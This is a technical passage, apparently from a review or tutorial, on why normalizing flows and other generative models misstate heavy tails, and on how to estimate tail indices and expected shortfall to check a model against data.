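At the 99.9% level, the true expected shortfall is 15.0 and this map gives 14.8. At the 1-in-3.5-million level, the true value is 228 and the map gives 84. By the formula for the loss beyond a threshold, the map loses 0.34 nats per exceedance of 31.6, or 0.00001 nats per observation. The model therefore looks nearly perfect in any realistic test, but it puts the 1-in-a-billion value at 121 instead of 1,005.

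So the theorem alone doesn't show that a flow will misstate a 99% or 99.9% quantile. Engel and colleagues describe their own bound as asymptotic and say it constrains little at the quantiles where people measure risk, since a moderate L is enough there. Liang and colleagues note that the theorem is compatible with proofs that certain flows can approximate any distribution. Finite mixtures of Gaussians can come arbitrarily close to a heavy-tailed distribution, even though each mixture is light-tailed.

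The steep part of the map is hard to learn. At the edge of a 10,000-point sample, the map needs a slope of 28 to reach the Pareto with α = 3 and about 200 to reach the one with α = 2. The network has to learn this from only about 13 points beyond z = 3. Engel and colleagues trained five kinds of neural generator, including continuous flows and a diffusion sampler, on returns simulated from the jump-diffusion. When they raised the kurtosis of the returns (the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, which is 3 for a Gaussian) from 94 to 1,679, every generator became less accurate in the tails, less consistent from one training run to the next, or both.

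Their own method uses a discontinuous map that gives each training observation an equal share of the base distribution and interpolates between neighbouring observations. Its tail ratios stayed between 0.85 and 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. But since its samples lie on or between training observations, it can't produce a value beyond the largest one.

### Which architectures have the limit

In one dimension, each layer of an affine flow multiplies by a constant and adds a constant, because there are no earlier coordinates for these values to depend on. With a Gaussian base, the output is therefore Gaussian for any number of layers. In two dimensions, the second output of a layer is x₂ = μ(z₁) + σ(z₁)·z₂, so the scale σ can vary with z₁. Jaini and colleagues proved that such layers give a light-tailed output from a light-tailed base if σ is bounded above and μ is Lipschitz.

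These layers aren't necessarily Lipschitz, because the derivative of x₂ with respect to z₁ contains the term σ′(z₁)·z₂, which is unbounded if σ varies. But the proof requires only linear growth. If σ ≤ B and μ has Lipschitz constant M, then |x₂| is at most B|z₂| + M|z₁| plus a constant, and the exponential moment stays finite as before. A chain of such layers also grows at most linearly, even with permutations or other linear maps between them, so adding depth doesn't remove the limit.

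Whether σ is bounded depends on the implementation. The paper that introduced Real-NVP, a widely used affine flow, defines σ as the exponential of a neural network's output, which has no upper limit. But the code used exp(c·tanh(·)), which never exceeds exp(c), according to RBC Borealis, the company lab where Jaini did this work. Glow, a later flow for images, uses a sigmoid, which stays below one. These choices were originally made to stabilize training.

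An unbounded exponential scale can produce heavy tails, but it gives little control over them. Suppose the base coordinates are independent standard Gaussians and one layer computes x₂ = exp(z₁)·z₂. This output is heavy-tailed, but all its moments are finite, so its tail is lighter than any power law. If a second layer multiplies z₁ by exp(x₂), the result has no finite mean, and its tail is heavier than any power law. The tail of a target with α = 3 lies between these two.

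Jaini and colleagues found that exponential scales made training unstable on heavy-tailed data. *Stable Training of Normalizing Flows for High-dimensional Variational Inference* (2024) gives one reason deep Real-NVP models are unstable. If u is the largest scale in any layer and m is the largest base value or shift, a sample value after r layers can be of order m·u^r. With u = 2 and 30 layers, that is about a billion times m.

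Neural spline flows replace the affine formula with a flexible curve inside a box [−B, B] and leave values outside the box unchanged. If a single spline layer with B = 3 acts on a standard Gaussian, an output above 10 is exactly as likely as it is under the Gaussian, whatever the curve does inside the box. Laszkiewicz and colleagues note that stacking these layers complicates the analysis, because the linear layers in between can move points into or out of the box. Each layer still grows only linearly, so the tail stays light.

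Liang and colleagues also list two flows without the autoregressive structure, residual flows and the continuous flow FFJORD, as always Lipschitz. A residual layer adds to its input a function with Lipschitz constant below one, so it stretches distances by less than a factor of two, and a slope of 262 takes at least nine layers. A continuous flow moves each point along a learned velocity field. Tam and colleagues show that the logarithm of the map's slope is at most the integral, over time, of the size of the field's derivative. This integral must therefore be at least 5.6 wherever the map needs a slope of 262.

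Polynomial flows such as sum-of-squares (SOS) flows have unbounded slope. If Z is a standard Gaussian and k is odd, the probability that Z^k exceeds x is the probability that Z exceeds x^(1/k), which falls roughly like exp(−x^(2/k)/2). This is a heavy tail when k is 3 or more. But every moment of Z^k is finite, and Liang and colleagues proved that no polynomial of finite degree turns a Gaussian into a power law.

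Over a limited range, the tail of Z⁵ is hard to distinguish from a power law. The local tail index is the percentage by which the exceedance probability falls when the level rises by 1%. For Z⁵ it is 2.0 at the 1-in-741 level, 3.4 at the 1-in-31,600 level and 5.2 at the 1-in-3.5-million level. A sample of a few thousand points could easily look like a power law with α = 2.

### The Real-NVP experiment

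Jaini and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a bivariate Student-t with two degrees of freedom and used half of them to train Real-NVP models with a Gaussian base, a bounded scale, and two, three or five blocks of layers. They measured the tail using the lengths of the sampled vectors, whose quantile function Q(u) grows like (1 − u)^(−γ) as u approaches one. For a power law, γ is the shape ξ = 1/α. They estimated γ as 0.15 for the base, 0.81 for the target and 0.15 for the trained model. The results for the trained model were the same whether the scale came from a tanh or a sigmoid.

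The true coefficients are 0 for the Gaussian and 0.5 for the Student-t, so both estimates are too high. The Gaussian error arises because the local value of γ falls to zero very slowly. The quantile of the length is √(2 log(1/(1 − u))), so the local value is 1/(2 log(1/(1 − u))), which is still 0.15 near the 96th percentile. The same calculation for the Student-t gives 0.52 there, so it doesn't explain the estimate of 0.81. The estimator also gave 0.63 for another target, Neal's funnel, in which one Gaussian coordinate sets the logarithm of the other's variance. All of the funnel's moments are finite, and its true coefficient is 0. The experiment is better evidence that the model's tail resembles the base's than it is of the value of either tail index.

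SOS flows in the same setting scored 0.76 with two blocks and 0.81 with three, matching the target. Given the result on polynomials, this match can only mean that the flows imitate the target well over the sampled range, not that they produce a power law.

The paper reports average negative log-likelihoods on the test data of −3.95 for the true density and −3.82 for the model. The signs can't be right, because the true density has an expected log-likelihood of −log(2π) − 2 = −3.84, so its negative log-likelihood should be about +3.84. If the printed numbers are log-likelihoods, the model scores 0.13 nats better than the true density, which would be surprising. The most likely explanation is that the labels are also swapped. With 2,500 test points, the true density's average log-likelihood has a standard error of 0.04, so −3.82 is a typical value for it and −3.95 is not. In that case, the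 model is 0.13 nats worse than the true density.

Jaini and colleagues write that the quantile function of the model's samples exactly matches that of the base. This can hardly be literally true, since a model whose samples had the lengths of a standard Gaussian would lose several nats on these data. A match in shape after rescaling would be consistent with both results. The gap of 0.13 nats also reflects how inflexible a small affine flow is. The gap is nearly 200 times the loss from the exponential tail that started at the 99% quantile, but it does not show whether the error is in the bulk or the tail.

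### When some variables are heavy-tailed and others are not

A heavy-tailed base such as a Student-t can remedy light tails, but it can also give heavy tails to variables that should have light ones. Laszkiewicz and colleagues proved that if every marginal of the base is heavy-tailed, an affine flow gives an output whose marginals are all heavy-tailed. If a weather record combines light-tailed temperatures with heavy-tailed rainfall, such a flow would wrongly make the temperatures heavy-tailed.

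The proof is easiest when the base coordinates are independent. The j-th output is x_j = μ_j + σ_j·z_j. If the earlier coordinates are restricted to a bounded box with positive probability, μ_j is at least some number −m and σ_j is at least some s > 0. Then E[exp(λx_j)] is at least P(box) · exp(−λm) times the part of E[exp(λs·z_j)] that comes from positive z_j, which is infinite for every λ > 0. For dependent coordinates, the proof needs a mild condition on how fast the joint density falls relative to the marginals.

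They then trained neural spline flows on eight-dimensional data with one heavy-tailed marginal of tail index 2. With a Gaussian base, the model's expected shortfall was off by 29.6 on the heavy-tailed variable and by 0.60 on average across the light-tailed ones. A Student-t base with the same degrees of freedom for every coordinate reduced the heavy-tailed error to 4.2 but raised the average light-tailed error to 0.78. The average test loss only fell from 10.25 to 10.15 nats, so likelihood barely reflected either change in tail error.

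The order of the variables also matters. If the light-tailed coordinates come before the heavy-tailed ones, an affine layer with bounded scales and Lipschitz shifts preserves both kinds of tail. If a heavy-tailed coordinate comes before a light-tailed one, the shift or scale can make the light-tailed one heavy-tailed. *Stick-Breaking Mixture Normalizing Flows with Component-Wise Tail Adaptation for Variational Inference* (Han, Hwang and Chang, 2025) calls the general effect tail dominance. When a Lipschitz function of independent power-law variables grows at least in proportion to some of them, its output has the smallest tail index among those.

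For example, let X₁ and X₂ be independent Pareto variables with minimum 1 and tail indices 2 and 5. For large x, the probability that 0.1·X₁ + X₂ exceeds x is about 0.01·x^(−2) + x^(−5). The first term eventually dominates for any positive weight on X₁, however small. Most flows permute or linearly mix the coordinates between layers, so one heavy tail can spread to every output. Han and colleagues conclude that even a base with a separate tail index for each coordinate can't reliably preserve the differences between tails once the flow mixes coordinates.

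A heavy-tailed base with the wrong tail index is also hard to correct. If the base has P(|Z| > x) ≈ x^(−4), an L-Lipschitz map can make extremes up to about L⁴ times as frequent, but it can't lower the exponent below 4. Liang and colleagues proved that if the inverse map is also Lipschitz, the exponent can't change in either direction. The base must then have the right index, either estimated from the data or learned in training.

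Fassina, Cardoso and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions*, proved that maximum likelihood can still learn a heavy-tailed distribution if the family of flows contains it. Their bound on the KL divergence has one term for the best model in the family and another that shrinks like 1/√n with n observations, up to logarithms. The main condition is that log(p/q), the log ratio of true to model density, has at most exponential tails when x comes from the data. With a Gaussian base and an affine map, log(p/q) grows like x², so power-law data violate the condition. With a Student-t base, it grows only like log x, and the condition can hold.

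## Estimating the tail index from samples

Likelihood gives the tail little weight, so the tail needs a separate check. One check is to estimate the tail index α from held-out data and from the model's samples, then compare the two estimates.

The usual methods for estimating the tail index α discard most of the sample and use only the tail. Laszkiewicz and colleagues point out that fitting a whole distribution, such as a Student-t, to all the data gives a biased estimate. The tail index depends only on the tail, but nearly all the data lie in the bulk, so the fitted α mainly reflects the bulk.

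### The Hill estimator

Hill (1975), in *A Simple General Approach to Inference About the Tail of a Distribution*, assumed a form for the tail and nothing about the rest. Let u be the (k+1)-th largest of n observations, and let X₁, …, X_k be the k values above it. If the tail above u is Pareto, each of these has density α·u^α·x^(−α−1), and their log-likelihood is

k log α + kα log u − (α + 1) Σ log Xᵢ.

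Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives k/α = Σ log(Xᵢ/u), so the maximum-likelihood estimate α̂ satisfies

1/α̂ = (1/k) Σ log(Xᵢ/u).

The right-hand side is an estimate of the shape ξ. For example, if u = 10 and the five larger values are 11, 12, 14, 18 and 30, the logs of their ratios to u average 0.46, so α̂ is about 2.2.

Under the Pareto assumption, log(X/u) is exponentially distributed, with mean and standard deviation both equal to 1/α. The average of k such values has standard error 1/(α√k), so the standard error of α̂ is about α/√k. With n = 10,000, k = 100 and α̂ = 3, the standard error is 0.3 and the 95% interval is roughly 2.4 to 3.6.

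Fitting a Pareto distribution to all the data can give the wrong tail index. Suppose a variable starts at 1 and follows a Pareto distribution with α = 5 up to its 99% quantile, and with α = 2 beyond it. The average of log X is 0.99/5 + 0.01/2 = 0.203, so a fit to the whole sample gives α̂ ≈ 1/0.203 ≈ 4.9, although the true tail index is 2. With 10,000 points the standard error is only about 0.05, and more data would shrink it further without correcting the estimate.

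### Extrapolating to rarer events

People usually want α in order to estimate a quantile that the data don't reach. The quantile formula for a Pareto tail above u applies here, with k/n as the share above u and α̂ in place of α. For a small exceedance probability p it becomes Weissman's estimator:

Q(1 − p) = u · (k/(np))^(1/α̂)

For the one-in-a-million quantile in the example, k/(np) is 10,000. The estimated quantile is 21.5u at α̂ = 3, but the ends of the interval for α, 3.6 and 2.4, give 13u and 46u. Expected shortfall at that level is even less certain, ranging from 18u to 80u, because its multiplier α/(α − 1) also depends on α.

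The uncertainty grows with the distance of the extrapolation. Since log(Q/u) = ξ̂ · log(k/(np)), any error in ξ̂ is multiplied by log(k/(np)) in log(Q/u). This factor is 9.2 at one in a million. At one in 10,000, about as far as the sample reaches, it is 4.6 and the quantile lies between 3.6u and 6.8u.

Such extrapolation is sometimes unavoidable. After the flood of 1953, as Dekkers and de Haan recount, the Dutch government required sea dikes high enough that the water would top them with a probability of 1 in 10,000 in any year. No sea-level record is close to 10,000 years long. The interval from 13u to 46u also depends on the Pareto form holding that far into the tail, which 10,000 observations can't confirm.

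### How many values to keep

Few real tails are exactly Pareto, so the estimate depends on k. Suppose that P(X > x) = c·x^(−α)·(1 + d·x^(−β)) for large x, where the second term is the departure from a pure power law. The lecture notes *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator* derive the bias of 1/α̂ as approximately

−d·u^(−β) · β/(α(α + β)).

A higher threshold u reduces this bias, but it also leaves fewer observations above it, and the variance 1/(kα²) rises.

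For the Student-t with two degrees of freedom, d = −1.5 and β = 2, and the expected value of the estimate has a closed form. The table gives typical results for a sample of 10,000 from this distribution, whose true tail index is 2.

| k | Share of the sample | Typical α̂ with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.00 ± 1.24 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.97 ± 0.39 |
| 300 | 3% | 1.91 ± 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.70 ± 0.11 |
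| 2,000 | 20% | 1.39 ± 0.06 |

With k = 1,000 the interval is narrow and excludes the true value. The mean squared error is smallest when k is about 280 here, or 2.8% of the sample. For a million observations it is smallest when k is about 6,000, or 0.6%. For this reason, *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) advises against using a fixed share, such as the top 5%, at every sample size.

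In practice nobody knows d or β. The traditional approach is to graph the estimate against k, which is called a Hill plot, and read off the value where the curve is flat. Drees, de Haan and Resnick (2000) showed in *How to Make a Hill Plot* that this works well for Pareto data and often badly otherwise. For 5,000 draws from a stable distribution with α = 0.2, the ordinary plot gives almost no hint of the true value. A logarithmic axis for k spreads out the small values and makes the flat part easier to see. They recommend drawing both plots, since the ordinary one is better for Pareto data. Neighbouring points on either plot share nearly all their observations, so a flat stretch can arise by chance.

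The double bootstrap automates the choice. The error of the Hill estimator itself is unobservable, because α is unknown, so the method minimizes a related quantity whose ideal value is zero. Let M₁ be the average of log(Xᵢ/u) and M₂ the average of its square. For a Pareto tail M₂ is about 2M₁², so M₂ − 2M₁² should be close to zero. The procedure, which *Regression estimator for the tail index* (2017) describes, has three steps:

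1. Draw many samples of size m₁, smaller than n, from the data with replacement. Find the number of top values, r₁, that makes the average of (M₂ − 2M₁²)² smallest.
2. Do the same with samples of size m₂ = m₁²/n to get r₂.
3. Set k to r₁²/r₂, times a correction factor computed from r₁ and m₁.

The best k grows roughly as a power of the sample size. Let r₁ and r₂ be the best k at the two smaller sample sizes, m₁ and m₂. Since m₁²/m₂ = n, the ratio r₁²/r₂ estimates the best k at the full sample size n.

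The user still has to choose m₁ and the number of bootstrap samples. *Threshold Selection in Univariate Extreme Value Analysis* (2019) notes that the data-driven way to pick m₁ takes a lot of computation because it repeats the whole procedure for many candidate values. Drees and colleagues warn that these choices affect results in finite samples, though not in the limit.

On real data, the estimate depends heavily on the method. Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 ways of choosing a threshold and applied most of them to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padova. Across 21 methods, nearly all built on the Hill estimator, ξ ranged from 0.20 to 0.51 and the estimated 100-year rainfall from 48 to 348 mm. Another 14 methods, which fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, gave ξ between 0.07 and 0.24, but their estimates of the 100-year rainfall were all between 108 and 125 mm. Belzile and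 Davison conclude that no method is entirely satisfactory. In most data the bulk changes gradually into the tail, so there is no correct threshold.

### Estimators that allow light tails

The Hill estimate is positive for any sample, including one from a distribution with no tail index. For 10,000 Gaussian draws it is typically about 3.4 with k = 1,000, 7.7 with k = 100 and 12 with k = 10. A single estimate of 7.7 therefore doesn't distinguish a Gaussian from a power law.

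Studies that classify variables as heavy- or light-tailed use a cut-off. Laszkiewicz and colleagues call a variable light-tailed if its Hill estimate is above 10, and they apply the same rule to samples from their trained flows. The cut-off alone would misclassify some light tails, as the Gaussian figures show, so they first apply two estimators that allow ξ to be zero or negative, and use the Hill estimate only if at least one of these indicates a heavy tail. All three estimators use the double bootstrap, with code written for *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018). Laszkiewicz and colleagues still describe robust tail estimation as an unsolved problem and advise comparing several estimators.

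One of the two is the moment estimator, which Dekkers, Einmahl and de Haan (1989) introduced in *A Moment Estimator for the Index of an Extreme-Value Distribution*. It adds a correction to the Hill estimate of ξ:

ξ̂ = M₁ + 1 − ½ / (1 − M₁²/M₂)

For a Pareto tail, M₂ = 2M₁², so the fraction is ½/(1 − ½) = 1 and the correction is zero. For lighter tails, M₂ is smaller relative to M₁², so the correction is negative and the estimate can fall to zero or below.

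The other common choice is to fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses Xᵢ − u. Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, is an early source for inference from a threshold. With y = x − u, the fit maximizes

−k log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ log(1 + ξyᵢ/σ)

over both σ and ξ. There is no closed-form solution, so software does the search. Belzile and Davison fitted this distribution to ten million Gaussian values above the 90%, 95% and 99% quantiles and obtained ξ of −0.123, −0.117 and −0.088. The theoretical limit is zero, but the Gaussian approaches it so slowly that any realistic fit gives a negative value.

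Allowing for light tails makes the estimate noisier. For k exceedances, the standard error of ξ̂ is ξ/√k for Hill, √(1 + ξ²)/√k for the moment estimator and (1 + ξ)/√k for the generalized Pareto fit. With k = 100 and ξ = 1/3, these are 0.033, 0.105 and 0.133. The 95% generalized Pareto interval for ξ then runs from 0.07 to 0.59, which puts α between 1.7 and 14. Hill's interval is much shorter because the estimator assumes a power-law tail, which is often the assumption being tested.

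### What a finite sample can't show

No finite sample can prove that a tail is heavy, since the distribution could fall off like a Gaussian just beyond the largest observation. Even with a very large sample, the estimated index can be far from the limiting one. Belzile and Davison fitted generalized Pareto distributions to a million lognormal exceedances at each of several thresholds. The lognormal's limit is ξ = 0, but ξ̂ was 0.28 above the 80% quantile and still 0.22 above the 99% quantile, which corresponds to α of about 4.5. For the absolute value of a Student-t variable with six degrees of freedom, the estimates were too low. Its ξ is 0.17, but ξ̂ was 0.06 above the 80% quantile and 0.14 above the 99% quantile.

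A fitted tail index can give better quantile estimates than the true limiting value. When Belzile and Davison used the lognormal's true limit, ξ = 0, above the 99% quantile, their estimate of the 99.9% quantile was 13% too low, but with the fitted ξ it was within 1%. An estimated index therefore describes the tail over a range of levels, and two estimates are comparable only if they cover the same range.

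A Hill estimate from 10,000 samples of a flow with a Gaussian base might match the estimate from the data exactly, even though the flow's tail is light. But we can draw almost unlimited samples from the model. For example, the local index of the fifth power of a Gaussian rises further out in the tail, which a hundred million draws would reveal but ten thousand would not. An index that keeps rising with the threshold is evidence that the model has no power-law tail. We still would not know whether the data have one at those levels.

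A model can match the tail index and still produce extremes at the wrong rate. If it doubles every large value of a variable with α = 3, the tail index is still 3, but its samples exceed any high level eight times as often as they should.

### Preprocessing and dependence

Multiplying the data by a constant leaves Hill's estimate unchanged, because the constant cancels in Xᵢ/u, but adding a constant changes it. For a Pareto variable with minimum 1 and α = 2, the estimate from the top 1% of samples is typically 3.3 after adding 10 to every value and 1.7 after subtracting the mean. Standardizing data before training subtracts the mean, so estimates from standardized and raw data can disagree even though the tail index is the same. Aban and Meerschaert extend the Hill estimator to fit an unknown shift along with the index. The generalized Pareto fit avoids the problem because it uses only the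 distances above the threshold.

Taking absolute values, as Laszkiewicz and colleagues do, combines the two tails, and the heavier one determines the limiting index. If losses have α = 3 and gains have α = 6, the combined sample gives almost no information about the tail of the gains.

Clipping makes the tail look lighter. If a pipeline replaces every value above 2u with 2u, Hill's estimate for the same Pareto variable with α = 2 becomes 2.7. If the pipeline deletes those values instead, the estimate becomes 3.7. *Inference about the tail of a Distribution* (Nuyts, 2010) lists data cut to a finite range among the situations where the Hill estimator fails. But some quantities have a real upper limit. *Extreme value statistics for truncated Pareto-type distributions* (2014) gives maximum probable loss in insurance and maximum probable rainfall as examples where a Pareto distribution truncated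 at an upper limit is the appropriate model. Rounding also causes problems for methods that use the logs of differences between neighbouring values, because tied values have a difference of zero, whose log is undefined.

Extremes in a time series tend to come in clusters, such as several days of one storm. Drees and colleagues list many kinds of dependent series for which the Hill estimator still converges to the right value, but the formula α/√k then understates its error. In the worst case, 100 exceedances in clusters of four are only as informative as 25 independent ones. The standard error in the running example would then double to 0.6, and the interval for the one-in-a-million quantile would widen from 13u–46u to about 9u–160u. One remedy is to keep only the largest value in each cluster. Valiahdi, Mehrnia and colleagues (2026), in *EVT-Based Generative AI for Tail-Aware Channel Estimation*,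 thin out such bursts in radio measurements taken every two milliseconds before fitting a generalized Pareto distribution.

### Comparing the model with the data

*Radial Tail Repair* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello, 2026) compares data with the output of diffusion and flow models by estimating the tail index of each above a common threshold. It also records the share of each sample above that threshold, which shows errors in how often extreme values occur as well as in the shape of the tail. Choosing k separately for each sample would give the two estimates different biases even if the model were perfect, because a suitable k is a smaller share of a million model samples than of 10,000 data points.

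For independent samples, the standard error of the difference between the data and model estimates is √(α̂₁²/k₁ + α̂₂²/k₂). With 100 data exceedances, 10,000 model exceedances and both indices near 3, this is √(0.3² + 0.03²), or 0.30. More model samples can't bring the standard error below 0.3, so a data estimate of 3 is compatible with a model index anywhere from 2.4 to 3.6. Detecting a difference of 0.3 at two standard errors requires about 400 data exceedances, or 40,000 held-out points at a 1% threshold.

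A reasonable procedure is as follows:

1. Use data that played no part in training. If the designer set the model's base distribution from an estimated tail index, comparing the model with the same data would be circular. Apply identical clipping, rounding and shifts to both samples, and treat upper and lower tails separately.
2. Draw at least 50 times as many model samples as there are data points, so that the model's own sampling error is negligible.
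3. Choose several thresholds from the data alone, for instance those exceeded by 5%, 2% and 1% of the observations. Belzile and Davison suggest at least 20 exceedances for any fit.
4. At each threshold, record the share of each sample above it, the Hill estimate and a generalized Pareto estimate of ξ.
5. Resample the data with replacement, say 1,000 times, and repeat step 4 each time. For a time series, resample whole blocks, long enough to contain a cluster. The middle 95% of the differences between data and model gives an interval for each threshold.
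6. Draw a much larger sample from the model and repeat the estimates at higher thresholds, to see whether its index keeps rising.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 data points exceed u, with α̂ = 3, and 7,000 of a million model samples exceed u, with α̂ = 3.8. The indices differ by 0.8, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 1.4. The data's share of exceedances is 1% with a standard error of 0.1%, so the model's 0.7% is three standard errors too low. Both results indicate that the model's tail is too light. By Weissman's formula, the model's one-in-a-million value is about 10u, which is below the interval of 13u to 46u estimated from the data.

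If the interval for the difference contains zero, its width matters more than that fact. An interval from −0.6 to 0.6 is consistent with a severalfold error in a one-in-a-million quantile. With many variables, some intervals will also exclude zero by chance. In a model with 100 variables and perfect tails, about five intervals would exclude zero at each threshold.

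## Comparing expected shortfall and tail plots

A model that doubles every large value has the correct tail index, but its expected shortfall is twice what it should be. Expected shortfall depends on how often extremes occur as well as how large they are, and it has the same units as the data. One can check a model by estimating expected shortfall at the same level p from held-out data and from the model's samples, then comparing the two estimates.

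### Averaging the largest values

The simplest estimate of expected shortfall is the average of the observations above the sample's p-quantile. With n observations, these are the k = n(1 − p) largest. At the 99.9% level, 10,000 observations leave ten values to average.

For a Pareto tail with index α above 2, the standard error of this average is approximately

Q(p) · √(2 / ((α − 1)(α − 2)k)).

The formula follows from the central limit theorem for the estimator, which requires a finite variance. With ten values in the tail, the standard error is 14% of the expected shortfall at α = 4, 21% at α = 3 and 50% at α = 2.2. Reducing the standard error to 10% at the 99.9% level requires about 44,000 observations at α = 3 and 250,000 at α = 2.2.

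The sample estimate of expected shortfall has infinite variance when the tail index α is 2 or below. For a Pareto variable with α = 2 and minimum 1, the true expected shortfall at the 99.9% level is 63.2. With 10,000 points, the estimate is the average of the ten largest values. In about 1 sample in 100, the largest value is above 1,000, which alone adds more than 100 to the estimate. Most samples contain no value that large, and their estimates tend to be too low.

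Expected shortfall estimates become unreliable even before α falls to 2. *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk* simulated a million samples of 3,250 points each from a Pareto distribution with α = 2.2 and estimated the expected shortfall at the 90% level, where the true value is about 5.2. In 13,637 of the samples, the estimate was off by more than 1, and the largest estimate was 99. The paper also proves that the probability of a large error falls no faster than N^(−(α−1)) with sample size N, so at α = 2.2 ten times as much data reduces it at most 16-fold.

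Its remedy is to split the data into blocks of 250 points and estimate the expected shortfall in each. If the overall estimate lies outside the range from the 50th to the 60th percentile of the block estimates, the method moves it to the nearer end. The number of misses larger than 1 fell to 1,568, and the largest estimate was 7.8. But each block needs tail points, and ten values are too few to split. For 250 observations at the 99% level, which leave about three points in the tail, the paper concludes that any method without a model of the tail must fail.

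*Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) notes that for heavy tails and high levels, the error in estimating a quantile is typically much smaller than the error in estimating expected shortfall. For ten values and α = 3, the standard error is 11% for the quantile and 21% for expected shortfall.

When α is between 1 and 2, the estimate still converges, but slowly. *Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (Gamage, Gu et al., 2026) bounds the expected error by a term that shrinks like N^(−(q−1)/q) for any q below α. Halving this bound takes about eight times as much data at α = 1.5 and about two million times as much at α = 1.05. Tails this heavy occur in practice. Across the 64 Ohio basin river gauges in the study, the estimated tail index of daily streamflow ranged from 1.05 to 3.34, and it was below 2 at 51 of them.

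When α is 1 or below, the true expected shortfall is infinite, but the average of the largest values in any sample is finite and keeps growing with the sample size. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) points out that an infinite expected shortfall is hard to interpret as a capital reserve. In that case, comparing quantiles is a better model check.

### Fitting the tail first

The alternative is to fit a generalized Pareto distribution above a lower threshold u and calculate the expected shortfall from the fit. Let ξ be the fitted shape, β the fitted scale (σ in the earlier formulas) and s the share of observations above u. For levels p above 1 − s, the quantile is

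Q(p) = u + (β/ξ) · [(s/(1 − p))^ξ − 1],

as in *Bayesian analysis of extreme values in economic indexes and climate data* (2019). The excess over this higher level is again generalized Pareto, with the same shape and with scale β + ξ(Q(p) − u), a property that *Probability equivalent level of Value at Risk and higher-order Expected Shortfalls* (2022) uses to derive the expected shortfall. The mean of a generalized Pareto distribution is its scale divided by 1 − ξ, provided ξ is below 1. Adding that mean to Q(p) and simplifying gives

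ES(p) = (Q(p) + β − ξu)/(1 − ξ).

For example, if 1% of observations exceed u = 10 and the fit gives ξ = 0.25 and β = 4, the 99.9% quantile is 22.5 and the expected shortfall is (22.5 + 4 − 2.5)/0.75, or about 32.

A generalized Pareto fit uses more of the data than an average of the largest observations, but it has to estimate two parameters. A Pareto distribution with α = 3 and minimum 1 has an expected shortfall of 15.0 at the 99.9% level. With 10,000 observations, the standard error is 3.2 for the average of the top ten, 2.8 for a generalized Pareto fit to the top 100 and 2.2 for a fit to the top 500. Hill's estimate with the Pareto formula has a standard error of 2.0 using the top 100, because it assumes a power law. The generalized Pareto fit has a larger advantage over the average further into the tail. At the 99.99% level, the average reduces to the single largest observation, while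 the fit to the top 500 gives 32.3 with a standard error of 8.4.

These figures assume an exact Pareto tail. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, Godin and Yu, 2021) tested the estimators on fifteen heavy-tailed distributions at the 99.8% level, with 5,000 to 50,000 observations. The plain average had little bias but varied a lot from sample to sample, especially for the heaviest tails. The generalized Pareto estimate had a large bias when the tail approached its limiting form slowly. The paper's new estimator subtracts an estimate of that bias, and it had the smallest root-mean-square error in all but a few cases at 5,000 observations. In most cases, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, but for one slowly converging distribution they did so only 73% of the time, even with 50,000 observations.

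The formula fails if the fitted ξ is 1 or more. With 20 exceedances and a true ξ of 0.5, the standard error of ξ is about 0.34, so roughly 7% of samples would give no valid estimate.

For the model's samples, the plain average is usually better because we can draw as many samples as we need. A fit could also hide the error we are testing for. For example, a fit above the 99% quantile of the straight-line map from the Gaussian section would extrapolate a power law, although the map's tail is light.

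### Choosing levels and intervals

Two distributions can have the same expected shortfall at one level and differ elsewhere. The next table compares two models to the Pareto distribution with α = 3. Model A is the earlier model whose tail becomes exponential at the 99% quantile. Model B is a Pareto distribution with α = 2, scaled to have the correct expected shortfall at the 99% level.

| Level | Points left from 10,000 | True expected shortfall | Standard error from data | Model A | Model B |
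|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 4.07 | 0.12 | 4.07 | 3.11 |
| 99% | 100 | 6.96 | 0.46 | 6.96 | 6.96 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 15.0 | 3.2 | 12.3 | 22.0 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 32.3 | not meaningful | 17.7 | 69.6 |

Comparing expected shortfall only at 99% would miss the errors in both models. Model B's error is easiest to detect at 95%, where its expected shortfall is eight standard errors too low, but the practical harm is at higher levels, where it is too high. Model A's error at 99.9% is less than one standard error, so this comparison can't detect it with 10,000 observations. The comparison therefore needs several levels, including some with hundreds of observations beyond the threshold. The difference should keep its sign, because a model that is too low at one level and too high at another has a different fault from one that is too low throughout. Dividing the difference by the data's expected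 shortfall makes variables with different units comparable.

The bootstrap interval from the tail-index procedure also works for differences in expected shortfall. With ten tail points, though, it depends heavily on the largest observation, which is missing from about 37% of resamples and appears three or more times in 8%. No resample contains a larger value, so the interval can't account for more extreme outcomes. When the tail index α is 2 or below, the ordinary bootstrap for an average is not valid even in large samples.

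One can avoid this problem by drawing 1,000 samples from the model, each as large as the data set, and computing the same estimate for each one. If the data's estimate lies outside the middle 95% of these values, that is evidence that the data did not come from the model. The test also works when the variance is infinite, but it has little power to detect a model whose tail is too heavy, because estimates from that model's samples vary widely.

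Gamage and colleagues use expected shortfall to correct a trained model's samples as well as to check them. They move the samples until their expected shortfall approaches that of the target data at the level 1 − 3/N, which is roughly the average of the three largest observations. Across seven models and four data sets, the tail error fell by a geometric mean factor of 9.8. But the error was apparently measured against the same target sample that guided the correction, so the result is good evidence that the method can match a sample's extremes and much weaker evidence that it recovers the underlying distribution.

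### Quantile plots and survival plots

A quantile–quantile plot shows all levels at once. Each point pairs the i-th largest value in the data with the i-th largest value in a model sample of the same size. If the two distributions agree, the points lie near the diagonal. With the model on the vertical axis, points below the diagonal at the upper right mean that the model's extremes are too small.

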